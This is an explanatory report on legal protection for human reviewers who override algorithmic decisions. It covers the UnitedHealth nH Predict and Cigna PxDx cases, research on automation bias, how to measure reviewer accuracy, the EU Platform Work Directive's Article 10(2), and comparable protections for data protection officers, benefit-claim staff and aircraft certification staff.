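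The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, required UnitedHealth to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for all the care coordinators who make recommendations on post-acute care, the treatment that follows a hospital stay. The records must go back to November 2017. The plaintiffs wanted to see how naviHealth treated its staff, and UnitedHealth had handed over documents about the performance and pay of medical directors but resisted producing more. The magistrate judge considered it directly relevant whether incentives, discipline and evaluations had changed when the company began using nH Predict. The company must also disclose who sits on its internal AI review board. Herman (2026) reports that it had until 30 March to produce the documents.

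In the order, the judge treated a reviewer's working conditions as possible evidence of who or what made a decision. That could help people affected by AI decisions in other cases, who rarely know what targets the reviewers had. But a party can obtain documents by showing that they are relevant, which is much easier than proving a claim. The judge put off deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage, and refused to order disclosure of every naviHealth employee's disciplinary record.

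The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Pressure on reviewers could explain part of that rise, but so could the predictions themselves or a stricter policy that reviewers applied willingly.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group denied the central allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, meaning that it had not allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all affected patients. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the U.S. District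 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September required the parties to propose extensions, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September. The court has not yet decided whether the targets led to any wrongful denial.

### Review times at Cigna

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at Cigna, another large American insurer, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system, PxDx, flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed off the denials in batches. At that rate, 300,000 claims take 100 hours, compared with 5,000 hours at one minute each.

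Cigna said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill. A class action against Cigna similarly alleges that doctors denied about one claim a second, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The U.S. District Court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask for class certification.

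Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors could not have judged each claim individually. The average does not show why they moved so quickly. Cigna may have demanded speed, or the doctors may have trusted the matching rules. Software that lets people reject claims in batches also encourages them to do so, whatever their targets are. PxDx is much simpler than a predictive model such as nH Predict, but fast approval of a machine's output is a problem with any automated system, whether or not it uses AI.

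### How people respond to recommendations

The accounts from naviHealth and Cigna cannot show how far pressure, rather than other reasons, led reviewers to defer. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by studying decisions more systematically.

The economist Alex Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who decide whether defendants must pay to be released before trial. The judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others, so Albright could estimate the effect of the recommendation separately from the effect of the information about risk. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by about 40% in marginal cases.

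Albright argues that a recommendation reduces *d* in the formula above, the penalty for being wrong while agreeing with the system. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm also favoured release. Albright inferred this from the pattern of decisions and did not observe the judges' motives directly. The explanation is still plausible, and it means that blame can distort decisions even when no employer threatens the reviewer. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they are more likely to fear the public than a manager.

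The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on human oversight of biased AI recommendations with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many needed clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

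These professionals did not risk their real jobs by overriding the system in an experiment, so their deference had other causes. Stronger job protection alone would probably not have made them notice the bias. Still, the interviews suggest that employees can put their employer's interests first without being told to. Clear instructions to put fairness first might help, provided the employer's targets do not contradict them.

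Green cites more encouraging evidence in favour of human review from Allegheny County, where staff screen calls about possible child abuse with the help of a risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied decisions made while a technical fault caused the county's tool to display some incorrect scores. They compared these with the scores the tool should have shown and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

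A requirement for approval evidently does not stop all good overrides, although the staff might have made more of them without it. The staff also had some advantages over the professionals in the European experiment. They had callers' accounts and case records that could contradict a score, and they knew that a mistake in either direction could harm a family. An approval requirement may discourage far more overrides when reviewers have little information beyond the score or are blamed for only one kind of mistake.

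Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the EU AI Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be held accountable. Such standards could cover targets and blame as well as screen design.

### Why an override rate cannot rank reviewers

A manager who wants to avoid all these pressures still needs a way to tell good reviewers from bad ones. The override rate is easy to collect and looks objective, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose the benefits agency later investigates all 100 flags and finds that 20 were wrong. A's 30 overrides included 18 of these wrong flags, and B's 8 overrides included 7.

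| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 30 | 8 |
| Wrong flags overridden | 18 of 20 (90%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Correct flags overridden by mistake | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong flags left standing | 2 | 13 |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 14 |

A and B each made 14 mistakes, but most of A's cost the agency money and most of B's fell on claimants. At €1,000 a flag, A's 12 mistaken overrides cost the agency €12,000 that claimants owed, and the two errors A missed cost claimants €2,000. B's single mistaken override cost the agency €1,000, but the 13 errors B missed left claimants facing €13,000 in demands for money they did not owe. Anyone who thinks it is worse to take €1,000 from a person on benefits than to leave the same amount uncollected will prefer A, while someone mainly concerned with public money may prefer B.

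The agency's accounts would look better under B, but for a worse reason. The agency should recover €80,000, because 80 of the flags are correct. If every claimant pays, it recovers €70,000 under A and €92,000 under B. A manager who looks only at the money sees that B brings in €22,000 more, but €11,000 of that comes from the additional wrong flags that B let stand.

The override rate measures none of this. A third reviewer who overrode 30 flags at random would have the same rate as A, but on average would catch only six of the wrong flags and mistakenly override 24 correct ones. Comparing reviewers' override rates with the true error rate of 20% would not help either, because someone who overrode 20 flags at random would match that rate and catch an average of four errors.

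A limit on overrides does harm that even a perfect reviewer cannot prevent. With a cap of 10, at least 10 of the 20 wrong flags must stand. The result is likely to be worse with A, who is right on 60% of the 30 flags A wants to override. If A picked 10 of those at random, about six would be wrong flags, so about 14 wrong flags would stand. A could do better by choosing the clearest cases first. The cap would not affect B, who stays below it.

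The cap also stays the same when the system changes. If an update doubled the number of wrong flags to 40, the same limit would leave at least 30 standing. Reviewers could then correct a smaller share of the system's errors, but the agency's records would still show a steady override rate of 10%.

An unusual rate can be a good reason to examine the files, though it can't replace examining them. A sudden rise may mean that the system has developed a fault or that reviewers have misunderstood a new rule.

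### What re-checking a random sample would add

Organisations often check the decisions that are easiest to find. Suppose the benefits agency examined only overrides, which are easy to find because they need a superior's approval. It would discover 12 of A's mistakes and one of B's, but miss the two wrong flags that A upheld and the 13 that B upheld. B would appear to be a much better reviewer than A, although both made 14 mistakes.

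Appeals also reveal errors, but only in decisions that someone contests. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. The *Lokken* complaint alleges that about 90% of nH Predict denials were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. These success rates are a reason for concern, but they don't show how many of the denials that weren't appealed were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat the 90% figure as the algorithm's error rate, as some people have, even if the allegation is true.

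A random sample avoids this problem because every decision has a known chance of being checked, whether or not anyone objects to it. The agency should sample from the upheld flags as well as the overrides. Suppose it re-checks 25 of the flags each reviewer upheld. B upheld 92, of which 13 were wrong, so B's sample would contain three or four errors on average. A upheld 70, of which two were wrong, so A's sample would contain fewer than one on average. B's sample would have only about a 1% chance of containing no errors, compared with about 41% for A's.

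A sample of 25 is enough to reveal a large difference like this one but not to rank reviewers who perform similarly. An agency would need to combine results from several months before judging an individual reviewer. It would also need to assign flags at random, because a reviewer who receives the hardest ones will make more mistakes than an equally good colleague who receives easy ones.

The person who re-checks a flag should not know what the original reviewer decided or, where possible, what the AI system recommended. Otherwise the second check may repeat the automation bias of the first. That person also should not report to a manager whose budget depends on recovering overpayments.

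Re-checking works best when the facts can settle the question. Wage records can often show whether a claimant was overpaid. How many days of rehabilitation an injured person needed is harder to establish, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that the correct outcome may be difficult or impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. In those cases the agency could have two people judge each sampled file separately and record how often they disagree. A decision within the range of reasonable disagreement is not a proven mistake.

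A sample of ten of A's overrides would contain about four mistakes, and the agency would have good reason to ask why and to offer training. But the manager would also learn from the same exercise that A had caught most of the system's errors, and that B, whose override rate had attracted no attention, had missed most of them.

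## Legal protection for reviewers who override platform algorithms

If reviewer A checked decisions for a food-delivery app instead of a benefits agency, EU law would aim to protect A from losing the work. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), regulates digital labour platforms, which are companies that organise people's work through apps and websites. Article 10(2) requires these platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Like Article 26(2) of the AI Act, it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also gives them authority to override automated decisions and provides that they "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

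The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly throughout the EU. A directive instead requires each member state to pass its own law to achieve a stated result. Most states missed this directive's deadline of 2 December 2026.

### Who counts as an overseer

Under the directive, a business is a platform if it organises paid work at a customer's request, provides the service at least partly online, and uses automated systems to monitor workers or help make decisions about them. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that many companies outside the gig economy may therefore be covered. But the decisions must concern the people who do the work, so the directive does not protect reviewers of benefit claims, loans or medical care.

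Article 10(2) protects "persons" whom the platform has charged with oversight and evaluation, which should include freelancers as well as employees. The protection is less clear if the platform hires another company to run its system. According to a recital (an explanatory statement at the start of an EU law), the European Union intended platforms to keep their duties in that case. However, the overseer's manager may work for the contractor, and Article 10(2) does not specify whose retaliation it forbids. National laws could solve this by binding both companies.

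Platforms must oversee their systems continually and evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. The National Law Review cites the evaluations as one way the directive goes further than the AI Act. *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for trade unions, reports that a European Commission expert group suggests evaluating a representative sample of decisions. The group describes oversight as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that people monitor the system and intervene where necessary but do not control every decision. On this reading, the typical protected overseer watches a running system, and the platform could remove that person without interrupting it.

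### Employees who take, explain or review decisions

Other employees also make or explain decisions about workers. Under Article 10(5), only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 requires platforms to provide a contact person who can explain automated decisions, and to answer a worker's request for review within two weeks. The contact person must have the same competence, training and authority as an overseer. Neither provision expressly protects these employees.

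The directive expressly protects employees who check a sample of a platform's past decisions for errors and discrimination, but not those who handle individual cases. For example, when a delivery platform's software proposes closing a courier's account, one employee decides whether to close it, another explains the decision to the courier, and a third reviews it if the courier objects. Any of these three might displease the platform by taking the courier's side.

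The employee who decides on the closure can reasonably argue that they are protected. The title "Human oversight" covers all of Article 10, and refusing to close an account that the software has flagged is an override in the ordinary sense. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), by the European network of equality bodies, also describes the rule on suspending accounts as a guarantee of human oversight. The expert group's reading is less favourable, because someone who must approve every closure is "in the loop" rather than "on the loop".

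Employees who explain or review decisions under Article 11 have a weaker claim to protection. Their duties are in a separate article, and the EU's lawmakers considered naming reviewers in the protective clause but did not. A platform could assign both oversight and review to one person, in which case the protection would cover at least the oversight. It could also assign them to different people and keep the number of protected employees small.

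### How the protection grew during the negotiations

The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)762* (2021), the Commission said that human monitoring should safeguard workers' basic rights and their health and safety. The final recitals add that people managed by software may have no direct contact with a human manager. An overseer may therefore be the only person in the company who notices that the system is treating workers wrongly. In *How the EU would like to regulate work through digital work platforms*, the Brussels Privacy Hub interpreted the proposal as a safeguard against retaliation when someone challenges the algorithm.

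The proposal, which the Council of the EU published, protected overseers only "for overriding automated decisions or suggestions for decisions". The European Parliament kept this condition but wanted to name people who review decisions as well as those who oversee them. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, widened the range of protected conduct in its negotiating position (Council of the EU, 2023). It also added the words "or its equivalent" after "dismissal".

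| Version | People protected | Protected conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Those who monitor | Overriding |
| Parliament's amendment | Those who assess, oversee or review | Overriding |
| Council's position | Those who monitor and evaluate | Exercising their functions |
| Final directive | Those who oversee and evaluate | Exercising their functions |

The Council's change gives overseers much broader protection. Under the Commission's wording, a platform could have disciplined an overseer for reporting that its system discriminated against women, as long as the overseer had not overridden any decisions. It could also have penalised an overseer for spending an hour on a file and then upholding the decision. The final text protects overseers in both cases, and also when they uphold a decision that the platform wanted them to override.

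Parliament had less success with the scope of oversight. It wanted platforms to provide human oversight of all decisions affecting working conditions, but negotiators deleted this duty, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a table of their progress. The broader duty would probably have brought more employees under the clause.

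### Dismissal, discipline and reassignment

The final text protects overseers "where they exercise their functions". Read literally, this might stop a platform from dismissing an overseer for any reason while they hold the role. The recital on oversight supports a narrower reading, because it refers to protection "for exercising their functions". Under that reading, a platform could dismiss an overseer for theft or because it was closing an office, but not for doing the job.

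The phrase "or its equivalent" should cover ending a freelancer's contract and treating an employee so badly that they are forced to resign. Disciplinary measures include formal warnings and suspensions. "Other adverse treatment" is the broadest category, and the directive does not define it. A pay cut or a refused promotion would clearly qualify if the reason was the overseer's work. A cap on overrides, such as the 10% limit in the benefits example, is harder to classify. Disciplining an overseer for exceeding it would penalise them for exercising their functions, but the cap itself might not count as adverse treatment until the platform enforces it.

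The directive does not mention reassignment. Suppose a reviewer overrides 30 of 100 automated decisions to withhold couriers' bonuses, and the platform moves the reviewer to customer support at the same grade and pay. The platform could argue that the reviewer has lost neither money nor status, and that this directive, unlike the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, does not expressly list a transfer of duties as a form of retaliation. The reviewer could reply that the 2019 directive shows EU lawmakers already regarded transfers as a way to punish people, and that the word "other" in this directive is meant to cover measures its list leaves out.

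A has the better argument. The clause exists so that overseers can use their authority, and a transfer removes that authority as effectively as a dismissal. But A would have to show that the overrides were the reason for the transfer. A would find it even harder to challenge a platform that left A in the role and sent the doubtful decisions to someone else, because A might never learn of it.

### Proof and remedies

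The directive's later articles protect platform workers much more strongly than overseers. Article 22 protects people who perform platform work from adverse treatment after a complaint. Article 23 forbids dismissing them for exercising their rights under the directive. A worker who suspects they were dismissed for this reason may demand written reasons. If the worker establishes facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must generally prove it had another reason for the dismissal. Article 18 gives platform workers access to impartial dispute resolution and compensation.

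All three articles cover only "persons performing platform work", a term that includes couriers and drivers but not the office employee who checks the algorithm. An overseer could benefit from them only by also working through the platform. Any other overseer must prove why the platform acted, unless national law is more generous, and the platform holds most of the evidence.

Article 21 of the EU Platform Work Directive can help a reviewer who is transferred after overriding an algorithm, because it is not limited to platform workers. In proceedings concerning the directive's provisions, national courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. The Commission's proposal would have allowed this only in disputes about employment status. Under the final wording, the reviewer could ask for the manager's emails, other reviewers' override rates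 and the record of who proposed the transfer.

Data protection authorities can also enforce Article 10 "as far as data-protection matters are concerned", with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority might treat retaliation against overseers as a failure of human oversight or leave it to the labour courts. Member states must also set effective and dissuasive penalties for breaches of their national rules, but neither these penalties nor the fines would give A the job back.

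There is a similar gap in another EU directive, which requires protection for workers' representatives without specifying a procedure. In *Ingeniørforeningen i Danmark* (2010), the Court of Justice held that a dismissed representative must be able to have the reason for the dismissal checked in suitable proceedings, and that adequate penalties must apply if the representative was dismissed because of that role. The same reasoning would give overseers at least a right to a hearing, though not necessarily the easier burden of proof that platform workers have.

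### Could a platform still remove a bad overseer?

Employers could reasonably worry that Article 10(2) makes incompetent overseers impossible to remove, because almost everything overseers do at work, including making mistakes, is an exercise of their functions.

The clause does not require this result. The sentence before it obliges the platform to ensure that overseers are competent, which it could not do if it had to keep incompetent ones. The two sentences are consistent if a platform may act against an overseer for proven incompetence but not for disagreeing with the system. A blind re-check of a random sample of A's decisions could prove incompetence, but A's override rate could not. The platform would also have to hold overseers who miss errors to the same standard.

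Most of the public argument about the directive is over whether couriers and drivers are employees, not over protection for reviewers. The directive presumes that they are employees when the facts show that the platform directs and controls them. Lawyers at Littler, writing in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, expect this presumption to be particularly difficult for employers, though they also mention the stricter rules on automated systems. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive.

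Unions want states to go beyond the directive's minimum requirements. In Wray's guide, the European Trade Union Confederation accuses platforms of lobbying to dilute and delay the directive. The guide calls for fines linked to a platform's turnover, and for national laws that extend the rights on algorithmic management to all workers. None of its main proposals concerns overseers, but extending these rights could help them. If a state applied Article 10 to every employer that manages staff by algorithm, it would also protect the people who oversee scheduling software in a warehouse or a hospital. Workers would benefit too, because a courier's right to challenge a decision is less useful if the staff who could correct it are afraid to.

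### National laws after the deadline

Human Rights Watch counted three states that had written the directive into national law by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft. A later count by the news site EUobserver, reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), adds Lithuania to the states that met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive.

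A national law that copied Article 10(2) would satisfy its wording but leave the hardest questions to the courts. A stronger law would list reassignment as adverse treatment, require the employer to prove its reasons, and name the employees who take, explain and review decisions. States can do this because the directive sets only minimum standards. Poland's draft of August 2026 exceeds them on employment status, according to The Legal 500. It would let the labour inspectorate reclassify workers as employees, and would extend the presumption of employment to intermediaries.

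Transposition could also weaken existing rights. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to reduce protection elsewhere in its labour law (Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026)). Under the directive, states may not use it to justify lowering the general protection of platform workers. That rule does not mention overseers, although a recital refers more broadly to existing rights in the field.

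The Commission urged states on the day of the deadline to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. It can send a formal warning to a state that misses the deadline and eventually ask the Court of Justice to impose a fine. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for transposing the Whistleblower Directive late. Such fines push governments to legislate but do not compensate anyone who lost a job before they did.

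### What an overseer can do without a national law

If a private platform dismisses A in January 2027, in a country that has not transposed the directive, A cannot rely on Article 10(2) directly. The Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986), and confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994), that a directive does not itself impose obligations on private parties. If a public body owned the platform, A could try to invoke the clause against the platform, but would have to show that the clause is precise and unconditional enough for a court to apply.

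For a reviewer dismissed for overriding an algorithm, the best option is usually an ordinary claim for unfair dismissal. Under *Marleasing* (1990), national courts must interpret existing law in line with a directive as far as they can, and this duty applies in full once the deadline for implementing the directive has passed. If national law requires a valid reason for dismissal, a court could hold that overriding the algorithm is not one, but it could not rewrite a statute that clearly allowed the dismissal. This approach helps less with reassignment, because many countries have no comparable rule for it.

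Equality law may help if A overrode decisions because they discriminated. In *Hakelbracht* (2019), a Belgian shop manager lost her job after objecting to her employer's refusal to hire a pregnant candidate. The Court of Justice held that EU law protects employees who support a victim of sex discrimination, even informally. An overseer is in a similar position when stopping an algorithm from penalising women for taking maternity leave, but not when correcting a faulty location record.

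A could also sue the state. Under *Francovich* (1991), people can claim damages for losses a government caused by failing to transpose a directive. The directive must aim to give them rights that a court can identify, and the breach must be serious. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), the court held that taking no steps to transpose a directive by the deadline is a serious breach in itself. A would still have to prove that a national law would have prevented the loss, and the case could take years.

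### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower law already protects some reviewers, including many who do not work for platforms. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn through their work of breaches of EU law in certain fields, including data protection, and report them internally or to an authority, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The directive forbids retaliation such as dismissal, transfer of duties and negative performance assessments. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. An overseer who relies only on Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive does not benefit from this shift in the burden of proof.

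Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive's protection to people who report infringements of the Act. This will become more useful to reviewers in December 2027, when the human oversight duties take effect. Until then, a deployer that gives its reviewers no real authority does not breach Article 26(2), though it may already be breaching the GDPR. The Whistleblower Directive does not list the Platform Work Directive among the laws it covers, so someone who reports a platform for mistreating its overseers may need to rely on data protection law or a broader national statute.

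A reviewer who overrides a decision changes its outcome but does not report that the employer has broken the law, and often the employer hasn't. If software confuses two couriers with the same name, the reviewer who corrects the record has found a mistake but not necessarily an illegal act. A reviewer who sees a pattern can report it, for instance by telling the data protection authority that staff approve every suspension without reading the file. The law then protects the reviewer from retaliation for the report, but the employer can claim that it acted against the reviewer because of the overrides.

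In the British case *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure and then told the school what he had done. The Court of Appeal held that whistleblower law did not protect him, because the school had disciplined him for the break-in and not for the disclosure. Reviewers have permission to override, whereas the teacher had no permission to break in, but the law still protects only disclosures and not the other acts that accompany them.

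In the United States, public employees can lose constitutional protection for speaking up because they did so as part of their job. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because of errors in a search-warrant affidavit. He said that his superiors then reassigned him, transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the memo because he had written it as part of his official duties. Some American statutes protect such employees, but a reviewer must find one that covers the job. Article 10(2), by contrast, protects overseers for carrying out their duties.

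## Employees protected by law while they check their own employer

Several laws already protect employees who hold no judicial office but whose job includes finding fault with their employer. In Europe, data protection officers have had such protection since 2018. The United States has separate rules for people who decide benefit claims, for aircraft manufacturers' safety staff and for bank employees who test financial models.

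### Data protection officers

The GDPR requires public authorities to appoint a data protection officer, along with companies whose core activities include monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on data protection law, checks whether it complies, and cooperates with the regulator. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor.

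Under Article 38(3), the organisation must ensure that the officer receives no instructions about how to carry out these tasks. It may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks". The officer must report directly to the highest level of management. Article 38(6) lets the officer have other duties as long as they do not create a conflict of interests.

An organisation may still dismiss an officer for reasons unrelated to those tasks, unless national law is stricter. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered such a law in a German case, *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018 and gave her notice that July because it planned to outsource both jobs. German law allowed a company to dismiss its officer only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, and the lower courts held that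 a reorganisation was not serious enough.

The CJEU held that member states may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as national law lets an organisation dismiss an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or does not carry out the tasks properly. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled in the officer's favour. The GDPR alone would probably not have saved her job if the reorganisation was genuine. Some German lawyers had objected that the stricter German rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time.

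The judgment is also relevant to reassignment, because the court read Article 38(3) as covering any decision that ends the officer's duties, disadvantages the officer or amounts to a penalty, if the decision relates to the officer's tasks. It applied the same reading in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), where an employee who had lost the role of data protection officer sued to keep it. His employment was not in dispute. If reviewer A had been the benefits agency's data protection officer, and the agency had moved A because of unwelcome findings, keeping the same grade and pay would not have made the move lawful.

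X-FAB removed its officer for a different reason. He also chaired the works council, which represents the company's employees, and the regional data protection authority had asked the company to remove him. The CJEU held that national law may not keep an officer in post if a conflict of interests prevents them from working independently. A conflict may exist if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how personal data is processed, because the officer must review those decisions independently. National courts must determine whether there is a conflict by examining the organisation's structure and policies. The Federal Labour Court later held that the two roles were incompatible and upheld the removal.

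Regulators can fine an organisation that breaches Article 38 of the GDPR up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An officer can also sue, though the GDPR does not specify what a dismissed officer should receive. In a case that Chambers describes, the Brussels Labour Court found a breach because the employer had failed to prove that the dismissal was unrelated to the officer's role. It awarded the three months' salary the officer had requested. Requiring the employer to prove its reasons helped the officer a great deal, but a large company could easily afford three months' salary to get rid of a critic.

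The best evidence on how data protection officers fare comes from a 2023 investigation by 25 data protection authorities. Their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), considered the results encouraging. A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most officers said they could act independently and had clear tasks. The board also identified obstacles and recommended ways to strengthen the role, according to its page for the report, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

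These answers are only modest evidence that Article 38(3) works. The authorities sent their questionnaire to a selection of organisations, according to Inside Privacy, so officers who feared their employer had a reason to answer cautiously. Officers whose employers had already forced them out probably did not answer. The survey also did not compare officers with similar staff who have no legal protection.

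### People who decide benefit claims

Many Americans have disability or health insurance through a benefit plan at work. The same insurer often decides the claims and pays them, so it saves money by refusing them. In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that this is a conflict of interest, which courts must consider when they review a refusal.

A federal regulation is also meant to keep the conflict from influencing staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Claims procedure*, disability plans must decide claims in a way designed to ensure "the independence and impartiality of the persons involved in making the decision". Decisions about hiring, pay, termination, promotion and "other similar matters" must not depend on how likely a person is to support denying benefits. A matching rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) applies to employers' health plans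 and their insurers, except for some older plans.

The Department of Labor's *Claims Procedure for Plans Providing Disability Benefits* (2016) bars plans from paying bonuses based on the number of claims a person denies, and from choosing a medical expert for a reputation for particular outcomes in disputed cases. The rule protects experts who only advise on a claim as well as those who decide it. If a contractor employs these people, the plan must ensure through its contract and ongoing checks that the contractor follows the same rule. The department rejected a proposal to make medical consultants certify that they earn no more than 20% of their income from reviewing files for insurers and plans. It agreed that numerical limits might help, but said they needed a further proposal and public comment.

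The rule therefore covers kinds of pressure that a ban on dismissal would miss. A plan would break it by promoting someone for denying the most claims, even if nobody lost a job. Moving someone to other work for approving too many claims would probably count as a "similar matter". STAT's reporting on naviHealth concerned Medicare Advantage, which has its own federal rules. Under a rule like this one, naviHealth's targets for its case managers could be challenged, because an employee who missed them by seeking longer stays for patients could lose the job.

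A plan may still discipline staff for mistakes, set speed targets and tell staff how to interpret its terms. It must also have safeguards to ensure that staff follow those terms and treat similar claimants consistently. The regulation makes denying a disability claim more work than approving it, because the plan must explain a denial in detail, including why it disagreed with the claimant's doctors. A policy that requires reviewers to write reasons only when they override an AI system's refusal does the opposite, making approval more work.

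On appeal, the reviewer may not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to that decision. These requirements would suit appeals against AI decisions, but they were written for decisions made by people. If software denied the claim, the manager who runs the software could hear the appeal without clearly breaking the rule.

Insurers told the Department of Labor that computers decide most medical claims with little or no human involvement. The department replied that an insurer's conflict of interest could influence highly automated decisions as well as human ones. But the list of forbidden grounds in the rule protecting staff applies only to decisions about "any individual". The rule stops a plan from hiring a doctor because the doctor is likely to deny claims, but does not expressly stop it from buying a model for the same reason.

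The regulation lets the claimant enforce these rules, but gives the reviewer no remedy. If a disability plan breaks them, the claimant can usually sue without finishing the plan's own appeals. The court then treats the claim as denied "without the exercise of discretion", which can seriously weaken the plan's position because courts often defer to a plan's use of its discretion. The plan can avoid this penalty for a minor, harmless violation if it had a good reason and dealt with the claimant in good faith, but not if the violation was part of a pattern.

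A claimant must first find out how the plan treats its staff, and the Department of Labor said that the rule does not require plans to disclose more documents before a lawsuit. A reviewer fired for approving too many claims would know more about the pressure to deny them, but would need some other law to get the job back.

The evidence that the rule changed insurers' behaviour is weak. Some commenters opposed it as unnecessary, saying the industry already followed these practices. If they were right, the rule may have changed little at companies that already did so, though it could still deter others. The department did not consider voluntary practice an adequate substitute for a rule that applies to everyone.

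### Aircraft manufacturers' safety staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows some aircraft manufacturers to do part of its safety certification work through designated units made up of their own employees. In December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, Congress made it unlawful for supervisors at manufacturers of large aircraft to interfere with members of these units.

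The US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) defines interference in two ways. It covers "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude were meant to improperly influence a member's work. It also covers other duties that conflict with the member's certification work. A supervisor who threatens to transfer a member for refusing to approve an aircraft would break the law.

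The words "blatant or egregious" leave room for quieter pressure. A supervisor could repeatedly mention the delivery date, or pass the member over for promotion without explanation. The section does not list dismissal, transfer or loss of pay as forbidden acts, so a member would have to show that one of them was blatant enough to qualify. The reasonable-person test helps the member, who does not need to prove what the supervisor was thinking.

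Supervisors who interfere face civil penalties themselves. A member must promptly report interference to a designated office in the company. That office investigates and must then send the FAA the report, its findings and a description of any action it took. The section also requires the FAA to keep trying to reduce interference, but it does not give members a way to recover a lost job.

Later events suggest that the reforms reduced the pressure but did not end it. The same 2020 Act required the FAA to convene an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of its unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel found that some opportunities remained, particularly when the company set salaries or ranked staff for furlough (temporary unpaid leave). In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations.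 It said that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had found that it did not meet the standards. This was about three years after the ban. The proposed fine was against the company, whereas the ban penalises individual supervisors.

### Bank staff who validate models

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating which borrowers will repay. Validators test whether a model works and where it is likely to fail. They often work for the bank that wants to use the model.

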